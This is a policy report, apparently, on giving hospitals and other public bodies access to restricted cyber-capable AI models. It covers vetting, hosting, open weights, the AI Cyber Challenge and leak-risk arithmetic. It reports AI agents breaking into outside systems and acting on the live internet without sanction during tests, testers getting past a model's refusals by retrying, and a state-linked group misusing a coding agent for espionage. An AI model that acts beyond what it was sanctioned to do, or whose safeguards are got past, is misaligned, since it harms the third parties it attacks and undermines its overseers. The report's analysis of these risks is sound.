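A legal right to examine a model is of little use without people who can do it. Farrell wrote in April that the AI Office's technology specialists had contracts renewed yearly for at most six years, and that the post of lead scientific adviser, first advertised in late 2024, was still empty. He wants Europe to combine British expertise with its own enforcement powers. Member states might also supply some expertise. According to The Decoder, France set up an institute for AI evaluation, INESIA, in early 2025, and Spain has an agency, AESIA, to monitor the safe use of AI.

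Even a well-staffed AI Office could not use any of these articles to order Anthropic to give a Portuguese hospital an account, though it could examine Mythos, restrict it or have it recalled.

### From testing models to supplying them

An evaluation can help the hospital only indirectly, by leading the developer to improve a safeguard or the government to issue advice. Two days after the Mythos report, the British government wrote an open letter to business leaders about the danger. The institute recommended regular updates, strict control over who can log in, and good records of network activity. This advice was sound and free, but the hospital still could not use Mythos to test its patient records system.

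Britain gives cyber defence to other bodies. Professional Security's *Budget comments* describes a £70 million centre at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's security agency, which will use AI tools to find weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. After OpenAI's technology found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, 32 British government services went temporarily offline. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* reports that the NCSC worked with OpenAI to contain the damage.

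The testing institute could in principle become a broker, approving users for a model that the company runs, or a supplier, running the model itself. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would probably advise against either role, because they want the institute to avoid overstretching its technical staff and say it should not lead the use of AI across the public sector.

Parliament could authorise the institute to decide on applications and require companies that sell in Britain to follow its decisions. But an American order like the one in June would still prevent Anthropic from supplying British users. Anthropic could promise notice and a replacement model in a contract, but it could not promise to disobey its own government. Any British broker would therefore need an understanding with the US government as well as a statute.

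**Secure hosting.** A broker would need a protected system for applications and records, but the model would stay on the company's servers. A supplier would also need the model's weights and a data centre that can withstand attempts to steal them. CAISI can use classified facilities, which suit a few cleared testers, but thousands of hospital technicians could not work there.

Suppose 2,000 organisations apply each year, about the number of approved organisations and workspaces in OpenAI's programme in September. If each takes two days to check and one day to supervise, the institute would need about 27 full-time operational staff. A body with over 100 technical staff could manage this, especially as many of the recruits could be caseworkers. With 200,000 organisations, the lower end of what Anthropic expects, it would need about 2,700 people, unless it automated most of the checks as the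 companies have.

Anthropic's thousand runs over OpenBSD cost a little under $20,000 in total. Giving 2,000 organisations that much each for scans every year would cost the institute $40 million annually, about half its present budget, not including repairs.

**Separating testing from allocation.** An institute that had given 2,000 hospitals access to a model would find it awkward to announce a month later that the model was unsafe. Developers might also be less frank with testers who could use what they learned to demand access for others. Separation has a drawback, because the people who approve users need to know what the model can do, and a separate body would need time to read the testers' reports. But the testers can share their conclusions without voting on individual applicants.

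Britain could keep this separation by giving the allocation job to the NCSC, which already advises the organisations that would apply. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency that may have its own uses for an unpatched flaw, so a foreign company or a cautious hospital might hesitate to send it a list.

### Is a model safer in public hands?

A public institute doesn't need to sell accounts, so it has one less reason to admit a doubtful applicant. It must also explain its actions. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee about the loss of access to Mythos 5.1, whereas Anthropic declined to attend the European Parliament's hearing in May. These advantages make an institute more accountable, but they don't keep a model contained or intruders out.

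Containment has failed in tests run by both companies and a public institute. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during the companies' own tests. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents in the British institute's tests also took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term danger lies in how people deploy and contain models, and that any organisation can practise containment on its own infrastructure. If they are right, how well a model is isolated matters more than who owns the facility where it runs.

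Governments are also frequent targets. In late November an attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry forced services offline, and Burnham ordered a review of every department's cyber defences. The ministry is not connected to the institute, whose staff specialise in this danger. But a plan for public custody has to be based on the security that public bodies actually have, including those that would join later.

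A public copy of a model also rarely replaces the company's copy. Anthropic would keep its own copy of Mythos even if a government agency held another, so the risk of a leak from the agency would add to the risk of a leak from the company. Suppose the weights have a 2% chance of leaking from the company in a given year and a 1% chance of leaking from the agency, which is more careful. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is almost 3%. A broker that leaves the model on the company's servers avoids this added risk, but its records of which hospitals have which unpatched flaws would be worth stealing.

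## Can public bodies build or run such tools themselves?

An agency that wants to supply hospitals with Mythos needs Anthropic's consent, whether the agency only approves users or also holds the weights. Governments can avoid this dependence by funding open-source security software, running a published model on their own computers, or training a frontier model with public money. The best evidence concerns open-source security software, because the US government ran a large contest to produce it before Mythos existed.

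### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced the AI Cyber Challenge in 2023 and ran it with ARPA-H, a federal agency for health research. Entrants had to build "cyber reasoning systems", programs that find and repair software flaws without human help. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* puts the prize money at $30.5 million. Forty-two teams competed, and seven reached the final in August 2025.

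Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reconstruct the final from the teams' code and the organisers' records. Each system ran unattended for about 143 hours on challenges built from real programs, such as the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them written by hand so that a language model couldn't recall them from its training data. Each team could spend $85,000 on rented computers and $50,000 on commercial language models. The systems differed, but most worked through the same steps:

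1. Fuzzers bombarded the program with random inputs, while a language model read the code and wrote short scripts to generate inputs that would reach suspicious places.
2. When an input crashed the program, the system kept it as proof of the flaw.
3. A language model traced the crash to its cause and wrote a patch.
4. The system rebuilt the program with the patch, tried the crashing input again and usually ran the project's own tests. If something failed, the model received the error and made another attempt.
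5. The system removed duplicates and submitted the proof and the patch as a pair.

As with the FFmpeg flaw, a model that read the code could reach parts of a program that random inputs could not, for instance by working out how the program decompresses its input. Zhang and colleagues ran a standard fuzzer on the same targets under good conditions, and it found 34 of the planted flaws. The finalists' systems found 22 that it missed.

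A patch earned up to six points and a proof up to two. Late submissions earned less, and pairing a flaw with a bad patch lowered the score.

| Team | System | Final score | Points for patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Atlantis | 392.8 | 171.0 |
| Trail of Bits | Buttercup | 219.4 | 100.9 |
| Theori | RoboDuck | 210.7 | 101.6 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 68.8 |
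| Shellphish | Artiphishell | 135.9 | 54.3 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | BugBuster | 105.0 | 14.2 |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | 9.6 | 4.9 |

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won largely because its system kept running. Buttercup and RoboDuck both stopped working partway through the final. Zhang and colleagues think that a system that used only standard techniques, but reliably, would have finished in the top three. A government that commissions such a tool therefore has to pay for a lot of routine engineering as well as research.

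DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. (DARPA at first gave the number of planted flaws as 70, so some accounts show lower success rates.)

DARPA also gives an average cost of about $152 per task. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a "task" is any successful submission, which could be just a proof or a correct verdict on another tool's warning rather than a repaired flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total ($82,000 of it on language models), or about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched flaws. This figure is too high as a guide to future costs because seven teams were looking for the same flaws, but it also leaves out the salaries of the people who built the systems.

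The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12. Woeste writes that outside testers eventually reproduced 27 issues, but that some were not security problems. For example, the maintainers of Apache POI, a library that reads office documents, warn users to expect errors of any type when processing a file, so they don't treat such errors as vulnerabilities.

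Wrong patches are a bigger worry than disputed flaws. Zhang and colleagues found that about 84% of Team Atlanta's patches were correct, but only 32% of Theori's and 23% of FuzzingBrain's. Automatic tests don't catch every mistake. In a separate experiment with simpler repair agents, one patch stopped a crash in an image library but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) describes a manual review of 630 AI-written patches in which 20 to 40% were wrong even though they had passed every automatic check. In hospital software, a mistake like that could change a patient's record without causing a crash that anyone would notice.

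### Are the winning systems still in use?

All seven teams published their code, but for months hardly anyone else could run it. Chin, Kim and colleagues examined the seven systems in *OSS-CRS* and found that each depended on the competition's cloud set-up, which the organisers had since shut down. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines on Microsoft's cloud. Some teams had released versions that ran on a single machine, but nobody could easily combine one team's fuzzer with another's patching tool.

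Chin and colleagues built a free framework, also named OSS-CRS, to solve this. A user supplies a program's source code and a file listing the systems to run and the spending limit for each. The framework works with any project prepared for OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing service for open-source software, which covers more than 1,000 projects. After moving Atlantis to the framework, the team found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects, three of them severe.

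In April 2026 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body within the Linux Foundation, took on OSS-CRS, the successor to the contest that the US government had funded with tens of millions of dollars. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members* lists OSS-CRS as a "Sandbox" project, the level for young projects. OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026) record that by late April, less than a year after the contest, developers had added the bug-finding parts of all the finalists' systems, but work on running the framework on remote machines was waiting for Georgia Tech to provide a cloud account.

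DARPA did pay for some use of the systems after the final, offering the teams another $1.4 million to find flaws in important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite, and had earned $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw. The teams have continued since then. Woeste credits FuzzingBrain with 62 flaws in 26 projects, of which maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36.

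That is a patch rate of 58%, compared with 12% for the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by November. The comparison favours FuzzingBrain because it sent each project only a few reports, and Anthropic's total of 629 patched flaws is still more than 17 times FuzzingBrain's. But the difference in rates suggests that a small programme working at the maintainers' pace can get most of its findings fixed.

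Companies that run power grids, water systems and hospitals have been harder to sign up. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some companies thought their own security staff were enough, and others wanted the help but could not get internal permission.

In the most successful project, Trail of Bits and the US health department look for flaws in medical devices. A hospital usually has only the machine code inside its infusion pumps, not the source code. OSS-CRS can't use machine code, so Trail of Bits had to build a new system. Michael Brown, an engineer there, says the project has fixed many vulnerabilities with the help of healthcare providers and their suppliers.

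The finalists say their tools are much cheaper than the big AI companies' tools. Trent Brunson, also of Trail of Bits, says a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on Claude without realising it and find only minor bugs. He is describing a competitor's product and doesn't compare the tools on the same code.

Public funding also didn't make these systems independent of the AI companies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donated credits for the final, and nearly all the language models in it were commercial. According to Zhang and colleagues, only one team used an open model it had tuned itself. A government could suddenly lose access to the commercial models even if it owned all the surrounding code. OSS-CRS lets users choose which language model to connect, so a public body could switch to an open-weight one, but the contest provides almost no evidence of how well that would work.

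### Running a published model on public hardware

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and, as TechInformed reports, later released its weights under a custom licence. A week after the announcement, the British and American testing institutes published a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026). They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that gives a model credit for each stage of an attack, from triggering the flaw to running the attacker's own code.

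Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, at 24%. It earned points only in the earlier stages, because it never ran its own code. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In The Last Ones, a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

The institutes call these results preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model at the time, and Kimi K3's overall cyber rating rests on ExploitBench alone. They also tested the American models with safeguards off, so ordinary customers get less help from those models than the testers did. Kimi K3 attempted every attack despite its own safeguards. The gap between Kimi K3 and the American models may therefore be smaller in practice for defenders without special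 approval, but it has probably grown for those with approval, because OpenAI reported 100% on ExploitBench for GPT-6 Astra about six weeks later.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months. The institute matched each open model with a closed one of similar ability and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short security tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the longer network attacks, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

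The institute made this estimate before it could test Kimi K3 in the same way, but the joint assessment fits the estimate fairly well. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 that Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, had reached. The institute warns that its estimate doesn't show how soon open models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Models that trail the frontier are cheaper to use. At advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did much worse on the network, so it may not be the best value. All these costs are far below the list price for the same number of fresh tokens, probably because developers charge less for text that a model rereads.

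The hardware is expensive, however. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, just holding the model would take 28 accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models) with 100 gigabytes of memory each. The text that each user sends takes up further memory. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot recommends linking 64 or more accelerators. A hospital would not buy such a machine to scan its patient records system, but a national agency could buy one and share it among hospitals.

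Woodward and Rogoyski estimate what a country would have to spend:

| What the country pays for | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Computers under national control that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Adapting an open-weight model to national needs | Under $10 million per model |
| Staff to test, adapt and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

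These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates rather than supplier quotes, but they indicate that many governments could afford a national service. The British institute's current budget is already of that order.

With such a service, the hospital could have its code scanned without sending a list of unpatched flaws abroad. No foreign government could switch off the model. The agency could also set its own safeguards, so the hospital would be less likely to face refusals like those Hugging Face met in July. Vetting would matter less than it does for Mythos, because a criminal the agency turned away could download the same model. The agency would still have to stop people from using its computers for attacks.

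Woodward and Rogoyski think much defensive work, such as reviewing code, sorting through logs and deciding what to patch first, doesn't need the best model. But they call an older model "a floor, not parity", because attackers may have something better. They recommend storing the weights locally and regularly practising the switch from a commercial model to the public one. If Anthropic's models went offline again, a hospital that had practised the switch would have a weaker tool instead of none.

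### Training a public frontier model

Training a model that matches Mythos or Astra would cost far more than running Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars to train a frontier model in 2026 and one to three billion by late 2027, although part of this projection comes from a consultancy. A cluster of 100,000 chips, the typical size for this work in 2026, costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. The developer also needs researchers with experience that few people outside the leading companies have.

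Existing public programmes are smaller or unfinished:

| Programme | Scale | What it can do for security now |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Switzerland's fully open model | An existing model that organisations can run themselves | Find flaws, suggest patches and analyse attack logs, with considerable limitations |
| Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer | About 5 megawatts | Provide computing power to run or adapt existing open models |
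| The European Union's planned AI "gigafactories" | Four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each | Nothing until they open |

Ibrahim relies on the assessment of Andrei Kucharavy, who leads security work on Apertus and says it was not designed for cybersecurity. Its openness makes it easier for outsiders to study than a closed model, but the hospital would probably get better security scans from one of the strong Chinese open-weight models. A consortium of British firms is also building an open-weight model on Isambard-AI and planned to release it in late 2026.

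The gigafactories come closest to frontier scale. The EU hopes to raise €200 billion for AI overall. Sharing the sites would give smaller member states more computing power than they could afford alone. One site would match a typical frontier cluster of 2026, but by then Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had about 550,000 chips in its Colossus 2 data centre. Europe would still have to import its chips and pay roughly twice the American price for electricity. The French AI and Digital Council, which called for European frontier research after the June shutdown, also warned against letting American companies take up the new computing power.

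A government that only wants a security tool would get poor value from training its own model about a year behind the frontier. Waiting would reduce the cost, because better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A training run that cost $400 million would cost around $140 million a year later. But Chinese developers have recently published models only four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, and anyone can download them without paying for the training.

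A government has better reasons to train its own model. It knows what data went into the model and doesn't depend on Moonshot or Z.ai to publish the next version. Those developers may stop publishing, and China's government could restrict them. Training a model also gives a country engineers who know how to adapt and test models, and it needs those engineers for a hosting service too.

Even if a government succeeded in building a public frontier model, it would still have to decide who could use it. If it published the weights, criminals and foreign armies could use them. If it kept them secret, it would have to check applicants, watch for misuse and protect the weights from thieves, just as Anthropic does. It would then control the tool as well as the rules for access, but at a cost of billions of dollars.

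### The dispute over open weights

A public hosting service depends on governments continuing to allow open-weight models. In July 2026, reports that the United States might restrict Chinese ones set off a lobbying fight. On 24 July, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and others published a joint statement, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, the signatories argued that defenders need models as capable as their attackers', and warned that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect.

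The leading closed-model developers did not sign the statement when it first appeared. That same week, OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite to policymakers in Washington, in talks about Chinese open-weight models. Both sides had money at stake, because NVIDIA sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers to free models.

The British institute, which sells neither, sees both benefits and dangers in open-weight models. Organisations can rely on such a model not to change or disappear, but its developer can no longer watch for misuse or ban a user. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks in the institute's tests, but the testers got past these refusals without altering the model, simply by trying again. Ibrahim cites other work by the institute, which found that models with their safeguards removed gave substantially more help with criminal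 activity.

Kucharavy told Ibrahim that the recent break-ins by AI agents came from closed laboratories and that the main problem is poor supervision of those laboratories. The incidents show that keeping weights secret doesn't keep a model under control, but they don't show that open weights are safer. OpenAI could stop its agents once it found out what they had done, while a developer can't stop a similar model that a criminal runs on his own computers. Maxime Stauffer, the Geneva policy director, thinks that open models do more good than harm for now, but that the ability to withdraw them, which nobody currently has, may become important.

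Much of this dispute is about whether to publish a model. A health ministry that installs Kimi K3 to scan hospital software gives attackers almost nothing new, because Moonshot has already published the weights. If the same ministry paid for a much stronger model and then published it, the ministry would be responsible for any extra help this gave attackers. A government can therefore support public bodies hosting already published models and still oppose publishing a model as capable as Astra.

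Keeping the strongest models closed gives defenders time, but perhaps not enough. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, abilities that only vetted users had in spring will be freely available by autumn or early winter. At the rate maintainers have been patching the flaws Anthropic reported in open-source software, many of the flaws found in spring will probably still be unpatched by then.

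The Little Tech Association, a group of smaller technology companies, proposed a compromise two days before the joint statement. In a letter on behalf of 179 founders and member companies, it asked the US government to base safeguards on what a model can do, who uses it and how, instead of on whether its developer has published it. The association pointed out that most people will reach the largest open models through specialised cloud companies, which can verify customers, keep logs and limit use. This is plausible for small-time criminals, because the recommended hardware for Kimi K3 is 64 accelerators. Such controls would not stop a government or a rich criminal group with its own hardware, and smaller models may later do the same work on cheaper machines.

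The letter also accepts stricter rules for AI services run by foreign companies when they are used in government and critical infrastructure. It does not accept them for published models that organisations run on their own computers, unless the foreign developer keeps some control or can see the data. Under this rule, a European hospital agency with American suppliers could keep using Kimi K3 on its own hardware. If the US government imposed a broader ban, those suppliers might have to stop helping, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to obtain the weights lawfully in advance and to have enough of their own computers to run them.

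## How much risk does each additional user add?

A public agency that got thousands of hospitals access to Mythos would also give thieves thousands more accounts to steal. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, said every organisation Anthropic added made it more likely that the model would reach someone who shouldn't have it. He is right that each addition raises the risk, but how much depends on what leaks and whether anyone can undo the damage.

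### What can leak

Stolen model weights would do the most harm, because nobody could take them back. But customers of Anthropic and OpenAI never hold the weights, so approving another hospital barely changes the chance of this theft. That chance depends on how many places store the weights and how well each one guards them. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) relays a report that outside researchers used an AI agent to get into Anthropic's internal systems and reached some sales, personnel and IT data. Anthropic said they did not reach the weights. The account is second-hand, but it describes a weakness in the company's own systems that would exist however few customers it had.

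A thief can steal a user's login, or an approved user can turn out to be dishonest. Either can use the model until the developer notices and closes the account. Closing it stops further misuse through that account but does not recover data already stolen from a victim.

An attacker can use a list of unpatched flaws even without access to the model that found them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that Mythos had found tens of thousands of flaws that the company had not announced because only a small fraction had been fixed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*. Nobody can take back a leaked list, but it becomes less useful to attackers as people install patches. Most of the flaws Anthropic has reported in open-source software still have no known patch.

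### The unauthorised users of April 2026

Outsiders apparently gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) bases this on an anonymous source and documents its reporters saw. The group was a handful of people in a private online forum, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor. They still had access two weeks later.

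Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to its Mythos model through a supplier's systems. It told CBS News that it had so far found no breach beyond those systems. The group that gained access had used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Unauthorised users therefore gained access to the model, but there was no reported attack and no sign that anyone took the weights.

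Lindner concluded that if a random forum could gain access, China already had. That is possible, but the group included a contractor, an advantage that a foreign intelligence service may lack. The case is better evidence about where to look for leaks, because the reported weak point was one of Anthropic's suppliers, not one of the roughly 50 organisations in Project Glasswing. A programme with only ten members could have leaked in the same way.

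### A simple model

Suppose each user has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak in any given month, and that users leak independently of one another. The 0.1% is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple, not an estimate. Each user then has a 99.9% chance of getting through the month without a leak. For n users, the chance that all of them do is 0.999 multiplied by itself n times. If p is the monthly chance for one user, the chance of at least one leak is:

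1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses 52 users for Glasswing at its launch, 200 for its size in June, and 5,000 for a modest national programme.

| Users | Chance of at least one leak in a month | Chance added by one more user | Expected number of leaks in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 5% | 0.095 percentage points | 0.05 |
| 200 | 18% | 0.082 percentage points | 0.2 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.0007 percentage points | 5 |

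The third column is p(1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that the new user leaks and nobody else does. It matters when all users share one secret, such as a file of unpatched flaws, because a second leak does no further damage. If losing the file would cost $1 billion, the 53rd user adds about $949,000 to the expected loss each month, while the 5,001st adds about $6,700.

The last column matters when each leak harms only the people within reach of one account. If each leak costs $1 million, each user adds $1,000 a month to the expected loss, regardless of the programme's size. The total rises from $52,000 a month with 52 members to $5 million a month with 5,000.

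When all members share a secret, growth adds the most risk while the programme is small. Going from 52 members to 200 more than triples the chance of a leak. A programme of 5,000 will almost certainly lose the secret within a month, so turning away one more hospital protects very little. A large programme should therefore have no shared file. If each hospital sees only the flaws in its own systems, a leak exposes only that hospital.

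When harm is confined to one account, a large programme doesn't make the next user too dangerous. That user should get access if it is expected to prevent more damage than it causes. In the example, a hospital qualifies if its repairs prevent more than $1,000 of expected damage a month. A hospital with nobody to install patches might not qualify, even if its staff were perfectly honest.

### What a misused account can do

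The best-documented case of account misuse is the 2025 espionage campaign in which a group linked to the Chinese state, which Anthropic labelled GTG-1002, used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group broke into "a small number" of them.

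Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September and spent the next ten days tracing it, banning accounts as it identified them and warning the affected organisations. The model sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, which slowed the attackers. They still extracted private data from some victims, and banning their accounts could not recover it.

The attackers used an ordinary commercial product, so the case shows that people were already misusing capable models sold to the public before any vetted programme for Mythos existed. It does not show that vetting fails. A single group used several accounts and attacked about thirty organisations, so "one account" can be too small a unit for estimating risk. In the model, the $1 million would have to cover everything a user did before the developer stopped them. Faster detection reduces that figure for every user,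 so it may do more good in a large programme than turning away a few doubtful applicants.

Misuse has continued since. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware research, lists 37 group labels under Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, though some of those groups may not have been involved in hacking.

### Where the model goes wrong

The model's results depend heavily on what counts as a user. Lindner estimated that thousands of people had access to Mythos Preview through the first partner companies. If each person, rather than each company, had a 0.1% monthly chance of causing a leak, the original Glasswing would belong near the bottom row of the table. Anthropic's October rules allow up to 75 approved users in a Red Team account. At 0.1% each, 75 users would give one organisation a 7% monthly chance of a leak. Limiting users per organisation can therefore matter as much as limiting the number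 of organisations.

Some users are also more likely to leak than others. Anthropic started with some of the world's best-defended companies, and a wider programme will include many that are easier to break into. Adding 100 equally careful users to the group of 200 with an 18% chance of a leak raises that chance to 26%. If each new user is ten times as likely to leak as each existing one, it rises to 70%. This supports requirements such as phishing-resistant logins, because the least secure users can account for most of the risk.

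Leaks aren't independent either. Many customers might rely on the same login service, and one jailbreak could work on every account, so leaks tend to come in clusters. In the extreme case, all 5,000 users leak together or none do, and the chance of any leak in a given month is 0.1% instead of 99%. The expected number of leaks is still five a month, but they arrive 5,000 at once after a very long period with none. If the harm is confined to the leaked accounts, the average loss is unchanged, but an agency would find one huge incident much harder to handle than a steady series of small ones.

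Some of the risk also doesn't depend on the number of users, as the April case suggests. Suppose the developer and its suppliers have a 5% monthly chance of causing a leak themselves. With 52 users, the total monthly chance is then almost 10%, and removing every user would only lower it to 5%.

Finally, a second leak can still do harm. The forum members reportedly had no interest in hacking, and a ransomware gang that got in a month later would have been far more dangerous. A developer that stopped protecting access after the first leak would give up too early.

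### How long does the defenders' advantage last?

Restricting a model protects people only until attackers can get something equally good elsewhere. Suppose attackers would need six months to do that, and that a leak would give them the same ability permanently. The earlier the leak, the more of those six months defenders would lose. If each user adds a 0.1% risk of a leak per month, defenders would lose an average of 0.8 months with 52 users and 2.5 months with 200. With 5,000 users, the first leak would come after about six days on average, and defenders would lose 5.8 months.

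Most account leaks are less damaging than this, because the developer can close the account. The calculation applies better to stolen weights or a shared file of findings. It also leaves out the harm to defenders who never got access. A programme of 52 might keep most of its six months while leaving nearly every hospital without the tool.

Anthropic and outside experts have given similar estimates of the real interval:

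| Source | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher | April 2026 | Chinese models are roughly six months behind American ones in general ability |
| Dario Amodei | May 2026 | Chinese models are six to 12 months behind Anthropic's |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Many other companies will have models like Mythos within six to 12 months |

Bengio gave his estimate to Fortune (2026) and added that the gap did little to reduce the underlying risk. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber tests and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. On that trend, an equally strong model would have appeared in about November 2026.

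OpenAI needed far less time. Within about three weeks of its report on Mythos Preview, AISI, the British testing institute, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish. Anthropic had warned in June that competitors might release such models without safeguards against misuse, but OpenAI restricted its model's most dangerous functions. OpenAI therefore ended Anthropic's lead without giving attackers the same freedom as defenders.

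Models that anyone can download are a better measure of when restricting access stops working. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 won praise for matching Claude Opus 4.8 at working independently, and leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that a sharp rise in AI-driven cyber threats was only months away. But the British institute's tests that summer put both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 behind the best closed models.

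Those tests came too early to settle Anthropic's forecasts. Six months after Amodei's statement in May was November, and 12 months after it will be May 2027. So far, the leading American competitor appears to have moved faster than forecast, while the forecasts for open-weight models remain unproven. The restricted models have also improved, so defenders with access to the newest one may keep a lead even after attackers can match the original Mythos. That gives a developer reason to relax the rules on old models while keeping new ones restricted.

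Amodei also said companies had roughly six to 12 months to fix the flaws Mythos had found. Open-source maintainers are far behind that schedule. Restricting the model for longer would give them more time to fix the flaws, but it would not add staff.

### Does public administration change the risk?

Moving the decision from Anthropic to a public agency changes the probability or severity of a leak only if the agency picks different users, holds them to different security standards or stores something the company did not. Otherwise, the same hospital technician would use the same model on the same servers.

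An agency could lower the probability of an account leak for each user. A health regulator, for example, may already inspect hospitals and know which ones have competent security staff, while Anthropic has to judge them from documents. But the usual reason for public access is to reach more organisations. If an agency halved the monthly risk per user to 0.05% and admitted 5,000 users instead of 200, the expected number of account leaks would rise from 0.2 to 2.5 a month. That could still be worthwhile, because the programme would protect 25 times as many organisations, but the agency would have to plan for regular incidents.

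The damage from a leak depends mostly on what the agency keeps. A single database of every hospital's unpatched flaws would do enormous damage the first time it leaked. If the hospitals kept their own findings and the company kept the model weights, a break-in at the agency would expose little more than a list of approved users. A government can also limit the harm by warning victims quickly and prosecuting dishonest users, but it can do both even if Anthropic approves the accounts.

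A trustworthy user can still use these tools unsafely, as the British institute's incident in July showed. Its agents took sustained action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the institute had switched off some of the developers' safeguards, deliberately given the agents internet access and not told them explicitly what was forbidden online. The institute stopped the tests once it detected the activity. Better vetting would not have prevented the incident, because any vetting scheme would have approved the institute as a user. Clear limits on what the agents could reach might have prevented it, and either a company or a government can set such limits.

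## What do older shared-access institutions show?

No public body has yet given thousands of outside organisations access to a restricted AI model, but governments have spent decades deciding who may use other scarce, sensitive or vital resources. Five of these arrangements are relevant to frontier AI: a catalogue of software flaws, committees that release genetic data, grants of supercomputer time, a US process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret, and satellite navigation.

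### The common catalogue of software flaws

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly disclosed security flaw one number, which security tools and warnings around the world use. Before it existed, one flaw could have several names. *CVE at a Crossroads* (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, 2025) takes an example from the 1999 paper that proposed the programme, about a flaw found in 1991 in a common system for sharing files over a network. One security product listed the flaw as "nfs-guess", another gave it a different name, and an official advisory covered it along with other flaws under a third title. Defenders had to compare the descriptions to work out that all three covered the same flaw.

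MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the programme. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, is its only sponsor, and anyone can use the catalogue for free. MITRE could not number every flaw itself, so it authorises others to do so. These "numbering authorities" are mostly software makers, with some researchers and national response teams. According to the CVE Program, there were 24 in 2016 and more than 530 by August 2026. How quickly a flaw gets a number depends on who assigns it. Eylam Milner, a co-founder of Echo, one of the numbering authorities, told IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) that some flaws get a number almost immediately and others wait weeks or months.

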